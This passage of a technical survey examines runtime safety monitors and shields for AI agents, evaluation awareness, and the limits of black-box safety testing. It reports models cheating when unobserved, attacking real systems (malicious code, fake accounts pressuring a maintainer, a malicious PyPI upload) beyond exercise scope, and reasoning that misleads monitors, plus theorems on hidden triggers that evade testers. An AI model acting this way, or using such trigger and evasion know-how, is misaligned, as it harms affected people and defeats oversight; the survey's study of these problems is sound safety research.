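A trace can visit a state more than once, but 100,000 traces would provide 12.9 million visits to each state only if every trace passed through every state 129 times. A household task is a short sequence of actions, such as picking something up, opening a cupboard, putting it in and closing the door. If H is 184, its largest value for a single transition, the formula without the square gives 529 × 184, or about 98,000. That is close to the published figure, so the researchers may have left out the square in their calculation.

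Adding 1 to every count also causes a problem, because the theorem allows smoothing to add at most a tenth to the statistical error. In the state "stove off, agent in the kitchen", the agent turned the stove on in 31 of 184 recorded steps. If this state has two possible next states, adding 1 to each count raises that probability from 16.8% to 17.2%, and the changes to the two transitions add up to 0.7 percentage points. This is acceptable if B is close to 1, but if B is 481, the theorem allows only about 0.002 points. With millions of visits, adding 1 would make almost no difference, so the condition fails only because there is so little data.

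The weaker guarantee covers only the probability of failure from the start of a run, not the risk in the later states where the monitor has to decide. With 185 traces, the researchers could say that a car breaks a rule on, for example, 20% to 40% of drives, but not how far off the risk estimate is in the middle of a left turn.

Both guarantees also apply only to the mix of inputs in the recordings. ProbGuard draws inputs uniformly by default, but engineers can change this if they know what real users ask for.

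### Predicting the run or recognizing the task

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes a similar monitor for an office agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. It is meant to catch leaks in which every step looks harmless on its own, such as when an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to someone outside the company. Each state records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules assign each combination to one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated.

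The researchers collected 357 runs of 40 tasks, learned a monitor from 285 of them and tested it on the other 72. The monitor detected 94.7% of the violations, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% of the violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of the safe runs.

These results may reflect the kind of task much more than any prediction of how a run will develop. The monitor had a separate chain for each of the four kinds of task. All 100 communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the 157 system administration and debugging runs did. The test set kept the same proportions. A rule that raised an alarm at the start of every communication or data-handling task, and at no other time, would therefore catch 36 of the 38 violations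 in the test set (94.7%) and flag 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%), exactly the rates the monitor achieved.

The labels are also questionable because they depend mostly on which tool the agent used and how sensitive the files were, not on what the agent wrote. An agent that removed all private details before sending an email could still be labeled as having leaked them.

*SafetyDrift* also contains a case of misspecification. A single chain for all tasks gives an agent at the "mild" level a 46% risk of a violation within five steps, but an agent at the "critical" level only a 30% risk. The mild states came disproportionately from communication tasks, where violations were certain. Using a separate chain for each kind of task restored the expected order.

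The chain has no state for finishing a task, so it implies that every agent will eventually commit a violation, even though 171 of the 357 runs ended without one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) avoids this problem by giving its chain two end states, success and failure, and computing the probability of reaching success before failure.

Other researchers have noticed that monitors can score well by recognizing the task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines how much of a monitor's score remains when the monitor only has to distinguish failed from successful runs of the same task by the same model. It cites the score of 0.94 that Cho and colleagues reported for complete traces from a set of customer-support tasks. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends the same comparison for coding agents, because a monitor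 can score well by recognizing hard tasks or weak models.

Knowing that a task is risky is useful, but it doesn't require a learned chain, and it doesn't help an operator decide which run to stop. The 0.63 for ProbGuard's household agent also pools different tasks, so it may overstate how well the monitor distinguishes runs of the same task.

### Updating the model during operation

ProbGuard and *SafetyDrift* use models that stay fixed once the agent is deployed. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) updates its model while the agent runs, because an agent's behavior and surroundings can change. Software records each tool call as a transition between developer-defined states. A background program updates the observed frequencies in a Markov decision process and periodically recomputes quantities such as the probability of success or the expected number of steps. If one of these crosses a limit,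 the program can alert a person or trigger an automatic response.

Koohestani demonstrated this on RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs and moves through stages such as understanding the bug, collecting information and trying a fix. A very high expected number of steps would suggest that the agent is stuck in a loop. *AgentGuard* is a proof of concept, without measured detection or false-alarm rates and without confidence bounds on the frequencies. (Koohestani also worked on TriCEGAR, which finds states automatically.)

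*AgentGuard*'s prediction of whether the agent will succeed could mislead an operator, because it is the highest probability of success under any choice of tools. In Koohestani's example, after forming a hypothesis the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. If searching led to a fix in 20% of cases and looking for similar calls in 40%, the agent would succeed 25% of the time, but the prediction would be 40%. Using the maximum for the probability of a violation errs on the side of caution.

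Continuous updating can correct a model that has gone out of date, but it can't warn of a kind of loss that has not yet happened in operation. The estimates are also least reliable just after a change, when there is little new data. Any added confidence bounds would have to remain valid under constant rechecking, as confidence sequences do.

### Learning a fallback along with the alarm

An alarm is useful only if something can still be done in response. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, therefore train a monitor together with a *fallback policy*, which supplies a safer action when the monitor rejects the agent's own. Their guardrail, ReGuard, learns by trial and error in a simulator that measures how far the situation is from a violation. It doesn't use an explicit model of states and transition probabilities.

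ReGuard learns a value Q(z, a) for taking action a in situation z. It is the smallest safety margin that will occur from then on if the agent takes this action and afterwards does everything it can to stay safe:

Q(z, a) = min{ margin after a, highest Q(z′, a′) over all next actions a′ },

where z′ is the next situation. (The formula leaves out chance, and the training uses a version that gives less weight to the distant future.) If Q is zero or less, even the best later actions can't prevent a violation, so the fallback policy takes over. In a shopping task with a $50 budget, the margin is the budget minus the total in the cart.

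The main test used a simulated car that had to avoid obstacles described to it in text. When ReGuard did all the steering, the car reached the goal safely in 77% of runs, compared with 85% for a version with access to the exact positions and 44% for the best other method trained or run without such information. The monitor was weaker than the fallback policy, recognizing only 56% of the actions from which that policy could not recover.

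Pandya and colleagues also tested a monitor that checks only whether the next step will cause a crash and, if so, ends the simulation. It had the lowest failure rate because the simulation ended before the car hit anything, but the car reached its goal no more often than without a monitor. Adding a separately trained fallback policy barely helped, because the alarm came too late for any steering to avoid the crash.

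The other tests were less demanding. In the shopping task, ReGuard kept the cart within budget in 7 of 8 cases, the same as GPT-4o without special training. When it could only advise a simulated driver, failures fell from 55% to 25%. When the driver followed only advice that sounded urgent, failures fell from 68% to 57%.

ReGuard provides no bound on the error in Q, so it offers no statistical guarantee. It also needs a simulator that reliably labels outcomes as safe or unsafe, and Pandya and colleagues call building one an open problem for many kinds of agent.

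*DreamGuard* (2026) instead keeps a compact, learned summary of the run and uses it to estimate the risk over several horizons before each action. It intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of long unsafe runs. This figure is weak evidence on its own, because a monitor that stopped every run immediately would reach 100%.

Better forecasts may not make agents much safer. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2026) tested guardrails that forecast an action's consequences, using seven language models in two environments. Relying more on prediction didn't steadily improve safety, could reduce the number of completed tasks, and made the agents much more expensive to run. The forecasts became considerably less reliable at longer horizons, where a warning would be most useful.

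### When intervening makes things worse

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) found that an accurate monitor can do more harm than good. The monitor, a small language model, predicted whether a run would fail with a score of 0.94. When the predicted probability of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning. On a set of research questions, these interventions reduced the success rate of an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38.5% at best. They made little difference to an agent based on GLM-4.7.

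The result depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it spoils. The success rate then changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d,

so intervening helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a pilot with 50 household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, which puts the break-even point at 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time without intervention, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or 4.5 percentage points. The full test, with 202 tasks, showed a gain of 2.8 points for the best method. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before putting any monitor into use.

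Some of the apparent rescues and disruptions are probably due to chance, because an agent can succeed in one run of a task and fail in the next even without intervention. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* therefore recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing actions that give the agent the same number of attempts.

For safety, the formula also needs to weight each outcome by how bad it is. The file-tidying agent loses data in 2% of runs. Suppose a warning prevents half of these losses but leaves the task unfinished in some of the safe runs. If a loss is no worse than an unfinished task, the warning is worthwhile only if it disrupts less than about 1% of the safe runs. If the lost data is an archive, and losing it is 100 times as bad as leaving a task unfinished, the warning is worthwhile even if it disrupts every safe run.

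### How interventions undermine the learned model

A chain learned from unmonitored runs describes how an agent behaves without intervention. Once the monitor intervenes, the agent enters situations that those runs don't contain, such as having just read a warning. ProbGuard doesn't update its chain during operation, so after a warning it reports the same risk as before until the agent moves to a different state, even if the agent has already changed its plans.

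Relearning the chain from monitored runs can be worse. The file-tidying agent has a 10% risk of losing data when it starts deleting without a backup, so a monitor with a 5% threshold warns it. Suppose the agent then stops and makes a backup in 19 of 20 cases. In the new recordings, only 0.5% of visits to "deleting without backup" end in a loss. A chain learned from them puts the risk below the threshold, so the monitor stops warning the agent, and the true risk returns to 10%. A monitor like *AgentGuard*, which updates its model continuously and can trigger automatic responses, could disable its own interventions in this way.

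Engineers can prevent this by including in the state whether the agent has received a warning. The learned model then needs enough data both with and without a warning. It still describes only the agent in the recordings, so a new version of the agent's language model would make it out of date.

### Shields

A *shield* checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces it if it is too dangerous. It uses a Markov decision process, which models the agent's decisions as actions without fixed probabilities. For the file-tidying agent, deleting without a backup is an action, and the 10% chance that this loses data is part of the environment's behavior. The model leaves out how often the agent chose to skip the backup, which was in 20% of runs. A guarantee that the shield keeps the risk below 5% can therefore hold for the recorded agent, an agent that has received a warning, and a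 later version of the agent.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that probabilistic safety guarantees are harder to provide than they look. A classical shield blocks every action that adds any risk, so it may block almost everything when outcomes are uncertain. A common alternative, the *δ-shield*, allows an action if it is not much riskier than the safest option. This gives no guarantee for the whole run, because small risks add up. An agent that takes a 1% risk at each of 20 steps has an 18% chance of a violation.

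Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both keep every agent within the permitted risk and avoid interfering with agents that are already within it. Suppose the permitted risk is 50%, and a run leads with equal probability to one of two situations. In each, the agent can choose either a safe action or an unsafe one that certainly causes a violation. An agent that chooses the unsafe action in only one situation stays within the limit, but an agent that chooses it in both always causes a violation. The shield has information only about the situation that occurred, not about what the agent would have done in the other. To keep every agent within the limit, it has to block the unsafe action in at least one situation. It then also interferes with an agent that chooses the unsafe action only in that situation, which was already within the limit.

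A shield therefore has to assume something about the runs it doesn't see. A *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst and is safe, but in experiments it allowed only the actions a classical shield allows. An *optimistic* shield assumes the best until the agent has used up the permitted risk. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its safety guarantee is weaker.

The most useful shield in the experiments starts out strict and becomes more permissive as it processes records of what agents have tried to do. It can do this from logs or during operation, and the risk bound holds throughout. It was significantly more permissive than the other safe shields, but it may need large numbers of records.

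All these guarantees hold only if the model of the environment is correct. If engineers learn that model from recordings, it can be wrong because of too little data or the wrong states, just like a model of the agent.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to learn a model of the environment while the shield is in use. The method updates the model, the shield and the agent's policy together, and accounts for safety during data collection. It doesn't need a simulator that can start from any chosen state.

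*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) deals with another source of uncertainty, which is that a security rule may depend on unreliable checks, such as a detector that sometimes misses personal data. If two detectors each miss 1% of cases and their errors are independent, they both miss the same case only 0.01% of the time. If they tend to fail on the same documents, that rate could be as high as 1%. The method computes an upper bound on the probability of a violation that holds however the errors are related. The bound still depends on the error rates of the individual checks, which someone has to measure.

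*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) explains that a shield for an agent with unreliable sensors remains valid when the agent's behavior changes, provided the shield is built from the sensors' error rates in each situation. The agent then encounters a different mix of situations, but the error rates in each one stay the same. If the error rates differ between the recordings and real use, the shield can allow for this only to a limited extent, by using ranges instead of single values.

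## Do AI systems behave differently when they think they are being tested?

On the slow office network, the file-tidying agent made fewer backups than in the recordings, so its monitor understated the risk. The monitor would also understate the risk if the agent made a backup in 80% of test runs but only 50% of runs for real users. The agent's chain would then be accurate for the *test regime* (the conditions under which testers collected the traces) but wrong for the *deployment regime* (the conditions under which people later use the agent).

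One possible cause of such a difference is *evaluation awareness*, an AI system's ability to tell, or its stated belief, that it is in a test. Say the agent takes 80% of tests and 20% of real runs for tests, and makes a backup in 90% of the runs it takes for tests and 40% of the others. If nothing else differs between the two regimes, the gap in the backup rate is

(0.8 − 0.2) × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.30.

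The first factor measures how well the agent recognizes tests, and the second measures how much believing it is in a test changes its behavior. If either is zero, there is no gap. For example, if a model recognizes every test but acts the same everywhere, recordings of its behavior in tests still match its behavior elsewhere. A model can also write that it is in a test, or carry that information in its internal activations, without acting on it. Recognizing a test, saying so and behaving differently therefore each need separate evidence. There is far more evidence that models recognize tests than that this changes their behavior.

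### Telling tests from real use

Needham, Edkins and colleagues were the first to systematically measure how well models recognize tests, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models whether each came from a test. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents. Guessing would score 0.5, and a score of 0.83 means that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one 83% of the time. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), even the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

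*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

They also found two problems with earlier measurements. The best questions for one model can work badly for another, and using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08. The larger problem is that models respond to the style of the model that wrote the transcript. On real coding conversations, the judges answered "test" 41% of the time when a Claude Opus model had taken part and 60% when a Gemini model had. If a comparison uses tests from one model and real conversations from another, it partly measures this difference in style.

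The question "Is this a test?" is also ambiguous. On a set of software-repair tasks, GPT-5.4 answered "test" at most 5% of the time when asked about the motivation behind the task, but more than 89% of the time when asked where the transcript came from. Both answers are reasonable, because benchmark designers often copy real bugs.

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, because the model is given the question along with the transcript. The scores are an upper limit only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic.

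In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told in their instructions that they were deployed still estimated a 15% to 55% probability that they were being tested. Text in the style of an AI researcher raised this estimate by 13% to 27%, regardless of the instructions.

An agent can also search its environment for evidence that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes an April 2026 experiment in *Updates on AISI's work*. Its staff ran an open-source agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, after taking steps to hide who owned the sandbox. The agent still identified the institute by name and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

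### What models write and what their activations contain

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and testers can search this *chain of thought* for remarks about tests. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, a safety lab, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of runs on scheming tests. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. Models that don't write out their reasoning made such remarks in under 1% of runs, but they didn't clearly behave as if they were unaware of being tested.

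These rates mean little without a comparison from real use, where models also sometimes remark that they may be in a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a new language model, makes this comparison. Beam made such remarks about as often in safety tests as in ordinary traffic, except in a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The developer adds that a model may be aware of a test without remarking on it.

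Researchers can look for unstated awareness in the activations of models whose weights are public. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, studied 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. He took 203 pairs of prompts, one labeled as a test and one as real use, and recorded each model's activations at every layer. The difference between the two averages gives a direction,

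d = (μ_test − μ_real) / ‖μ_test − μ_real‖.

Manek then measured how far the activations for 400 new items pointed along d. At each model's best layer, this *probe* separated tests from real use with a score between 0.59 and 0.87. When he asked the models directly, their accuracy ranged from 48% to 77%, and several scored close to chance.

Manek found that evaluation awareness did not grow steadily with model size, contrary to an earlier study's conclusion. In the Gemma 2 family, the probe's score fell from 0.76 to 0.59 as the models grew from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and in the Qwen 2.5 family it rose, fell and partly recovered. He chose the best layer using the same items he used to compute the score, which inflates all the scores somewhat, so 0.59 is weak evidence of any awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports best-layer scores above 0.7 for all six models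 in its study.

A probe shows that the distinction can be read from the model's activations, but not that the model uses it. The highest probe score, 0.87, came from a one-billion-parameter Llama model that was right only 51% of the time when asked and gave a usable answer to only 60% of the items. The probe may have picked up a difference in wording that doesn't affect what the model does.

In the system card it published with Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic tried to measure whether the model's awareness of being tested affected its decisions. An investigator with tools for reading activations reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026)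 reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

cheema objects that the card gives almost no information about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection seems right. The 43% is a judgment about why the model made a choice, and checking it would require running the same situation again without the awareness.

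### Changing the belief and measuring the behavior

The simplest experiment keeps the task fixed and adds a sentence about testing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious chance to cheat and, in some runs, told them that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. This reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 (the same model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards) from 34% of runs to 7%. Fable 5.1's cheating fell only from 57% to 53%.

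This is the clearest sign of an effect in a current model, but it comes from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it tentative. The line may also have worked as an instruction. Because it mentions measuring behavior, it draws attention to behavior, and that could make a model cheat less without changing its estimate of whether it is being tested. A control line that mentioned good conduct but not a benchmark would help separate the two explanations.

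Other observations in the same post are consistent with Fable 5.2 cheating less when it recognizes a test. It cheated in about 10% of runs across a benchmark of such bait tasks, compared with about 30% for the next-best model, Opus 5.5. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task that happened to have an exploitable flaw. peralice's impression is that the model exploits weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5 and has improved mainly on tasks that look like bait.

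Researchers can also directly strengthen or weaken a direction like Manek's d in the model's activations while it runs. Li and colleagues cite studies by Abdelnabi and Salem, by Hua and colleagues, and by Anthropic in which this changed safety-relevant behavior. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes related experiments on covert actions, meaning actions a model takes but doesn't disclose. Explicit reasoning about being tested could reduce such actions, and removing it could increase them. Part of these models' good behavior in tests therefore depended on recognizing the test.

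Such interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation, but they can have side effects. A direction that separates test prompts from real ones may also carry information about how formal or dangerous a prompt is, and changing the direction would then change that information too. A fair comparison needs a control that changes an unrelated direction by the same amount.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, instead trained open-weight models to make it harder for a probe to detect the setting from a chosen layer. He first built in failures that depended on a cue, such as writing insecure code when a trigger was present or agreeing with false scientific claims from a certain kind of user. The training reduced these failures without measurable loss of usefulness. The insecure-code failure disappeared even though the probe could still detect the setting, so a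 detectable distinction need not drive behavior. Because he built in the failures, the results don't show how often they arise in ordinary training.

### When test and real inputs simply differ

An agent with no notion of being tested can also behave differently in tests than in real use. Santos-Grueiro lists ordinary differences between the two settings, including prompt structure, available tools, formatting, and whether anything carries over from earlier sessions.

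Suppose the file-tidying agent skips the backup for 10% of small folders and 50% of large ones, because large backups are slow. In the tests, a quarter of the folders are large. In real use, three quarters are. The agent then skips the backup in

- 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50% = 20% of test runs
- 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 50% = 40% of real runs.

Comparing folders of the same size would show no difference in the agent's behavior under observation, but comparing only the totals might suggest that it behaves better when observed.

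The agent's remarks can mislead in the same way. Small, neat folders look artificial, so the agent might write "this may be a test" more often when it handles them. If it also skips fewer backups in those folders, runs with the remark would contain fewer skipped backups even if the remark had no effect. Experiments that hold the task fixed and change only whether the agent believes it is being tested are therefore better evidence than counts of remarks, no matter how many transcripts the counts cover.

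The cause of a gap between the agent's behavior in tests and in real use doesn't change the size of the monitor's error, but it does affect how engineers can fix it. If the gap comes from folder size, they can record the agent working in more large folders or add folder size to the model's states. Neither fix helps if the agent behaves differently because it is being tested.

### Real targets taken for simulated ones

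In the incidents of 2026, models attacked real systems while writing that the systems were simulated. People concerned about evaluation awareness usually assume instead that a model behaves better when it suspects a test.

In July 2026, UK AISI tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave them access to the open internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs.

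An obvious explanation for the attack was that Mythos 5 took its targets for part of the exercise, since it had called them "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by stopping the recorded run just before the attack and editing the summary of earlier work that the model reads when it resumes. They inserted as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, and separately asked it about the situation.

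After about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 31%.

Five other models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

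In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic had said in July that the models attacked because they believed their targets were simulated. It now considers that claim too strong, because the claim was based on what the models wrote.

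Anthropic showed the outputs from that run, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment in 1% of its steps, attributed the output to the simulation in 72%, and not addressed the question in the rest. Mythos 5 could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but not during a task that depended on attributing it to a simulation.

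Anthropic also reran the model from a point just before it settled on the upload, with extra technical signs that the system was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs both with and without the extra signs.

When a tool output included a plain statement that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued with the original upload, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. This seems to conflict with AISI's finding that 16 edits made no difference. The results may differ because Anthropic's statement was in the latest output, while AISI's edits were in a summary of past work. In a related test, a reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, and 40% when it came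 three turns earlier.

The model's belief about whether its target is real may also be the wrong one to vary. In another of the four incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognized that its target was a real company, but attacked because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. Clues that nobody had authorized the attack made it much less likely to proceed.

### Errors in both directions

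A model can mistake a test for real use, or the reverse, and in deployment it is nearly always wrong when it suspects a test. The agent from the start of this section suspects a test in 80% of tests and 20% of real runs. If one run in 1,000 is a test, then in a million runs it would suspect a test correctly 800 times and mistakenly 199,800 times.

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish a model's suspicion that its environment is simulated from its suspicion that someone is testing its conduct. Tests would overstate the danger in real use if the model takes more harmful actions because it thinks nothing around it is real, and understate it if the model takes fewer because it thinks its conduct is being examined. Either may happen, and a model can have both suspicions in the same run.

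They measured both in a larger experiment with eight models and 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, the main reason it gave when it did not, and the share in which it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
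|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
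| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because the model usually stated, correctly, that its environment was fake. It might behave differently on the real internet, though the attacks went beyond its instructions either way. GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles that might not exist elsewhere.

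Anthropic's later models suspected a test of their conduct much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs and identified the purpose in 45% of cases when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the drop from Mythos 5 to the later models is better conduct and how much is better recognition of tests. Anthropic has a similar difficulty with its own simulated version of the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did in about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

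Anthropic's formal risk estimates reflect this uncertainty. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low" because of the incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

A model's mistaken account of its situation can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the recorded incidents, the ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behavior. The ones that review the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI attack, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated and the harm as not real. An engineer who builds a monitor's states from an agent's remarks about its surroundings, instead of from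 its actions, would risk the same error.

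## What does a guarantee say about a system that can tell tests from real use?

Suppose that the file-tidying agent has two ways of working. In runs it takes for tests, it skips the backup 20% of the time and loses data in one in ten of those cases, so its loss rate is 2%. In runs it takes for real use, it always skips the backup and deletes more carelessly, and it loses data 20% of the time. It takes every test for a test, but it recognizes only 30% of real runs as real. Its loss rate in use is then

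0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%.

A company that records 18,445 test runs can guarantee, with 95% confidence, that its estimate is within one percentage point of 2%. More test runs bring the estimate closer to 2%, not to 7.4%. The PAC guarantee is still correct because it covers only the conditions under which the testers recorded the runs.

Write a for the loss rate in runs the agent takes for tests, b for the rate in runs it takes for real, and q for the share of real runs it recognizes. The rate in use is

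(1 − q) × a + q × b.

Test runs reveal only a. Even if the testers knew that q is 30%, b could be anything from zero to 100%, so the rate in use could be anywhere from 1.4% to 31.4%. If they don't know q either, the tests don't rule out any rate in use.

It hardly helps if the agent occasionally mistakes a test for real use. If this happens once in 1,000 tests, the overall loss rate in tests is 2.018%. About 18 of the 18,445 tests would show how the agent behaves in real use, and those tests would account for about 4 of the 370 losses.

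### Two models that pass the same tests

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, turns this problem into a theorem. The testers see only a model's inputs and outputs. The model may have a *trigger*, a hidden condition that changes its behavior, such as taking a run for real use. The theorem uses four quantities, and its ε and δ are not the ones in a PAC guarantee:

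- m is the number of tests.
- ε is an upper limit on the share of test inputs that activate the trigger.
- δ is a lower limit on the share of real inputs that activate it.
- L is the difference in average loss between inputs that activate the trigger and inputs that don't, on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 1 (the worst outcome).

The proof compares two models:

1. One model is safe. The other gives exactly the same outputs, except when an input activates its trigger.
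2. A random test input fails to activate the trigger with probability at least 1 − ε, so all m inputs fail to do so with probability at least (1 − ε)^m.
3. In that case, the testers have the same record whichever model they tested, so they must report the same risk for both.
4. The true risks in use differ by at least δL, so no single figure can be close to both.

Srivastava concludes that, for at least one of the two models, the expected error of any estimate is at least

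(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m.

Suppose testers run 1,000 tests (m = 1,000), one test input in 100,000 activates the trigger (ε = 0.00001), half of all real inputs do (δ = 0.5), and the trigger always leads to the worst outcome (L = 1). The bound is then 0.125 × 0.990, or about 0.12, so the testers' estimate of the risk is off by at least 12 percentage points on average for at least one of the two models. The four steps support a bound twice as high. The models' true risks are zero and 50%, so the best the testers can do is report 25%, which is off by 25 points either way.

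The bound shrinks with enough tests. By the rule of three, about 300,000 tests give a 95% chance of activating this trigger at least once. But if the agent never mistakes a test for real use, ε is zero, and the bound stays at δL/4 however many tests there are.

The trigger can be unrelated to recognizing tests. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that was tested in little snow but whose owner lives where it snows constantly.

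Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion without error bounds. If two models act alike in every situation the tests cover and differently elsewhere, no statistic computed from the tests can distinguish them. The theorem assumes such a pair exists, so the conclusion follows almost immediately, but it shows that collecting more data under the same test conditions can't solve the problem.

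Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with an agent that must cross a bridge over lava. In all 1,000 test layouts the bridge has visible guardrails, but in real use only half of the bridges do. One agent relies on the guardrails to find its way and fails without them. Another takes a risky shortcut whenever it sees few guardrails, because the shortcut saves steps. Both pass every test, so the results can't show whether an agent is merely fragile or pursues a different goal when the cue is missing.

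### Testers who choose their inputs

The bound so far assumes that testers draw their inputs at random. An *adaptive* tester chooses each input after seeing the previous outputs. To defeat such a tester, Srivastava spreads the trigger over all possible inputs with a hash function, a rule that gives each input an effectively random number. The trigger is active wherever this number falls below a cutoff, which happens for a share ε of the inputs. Earlier outputs then say nothing about where to look next, so m inputs activate the trigger with probability at most mε. The expected error is at least

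(εL/4) × (1 − mε).

With the same numbers as before, this is 0.0000025, or 50,000 times smaller than the bound for random testing. A trigger spread at random is as rare in real use as in tests, so the unsafe model fails in only about one real run in 100,000.

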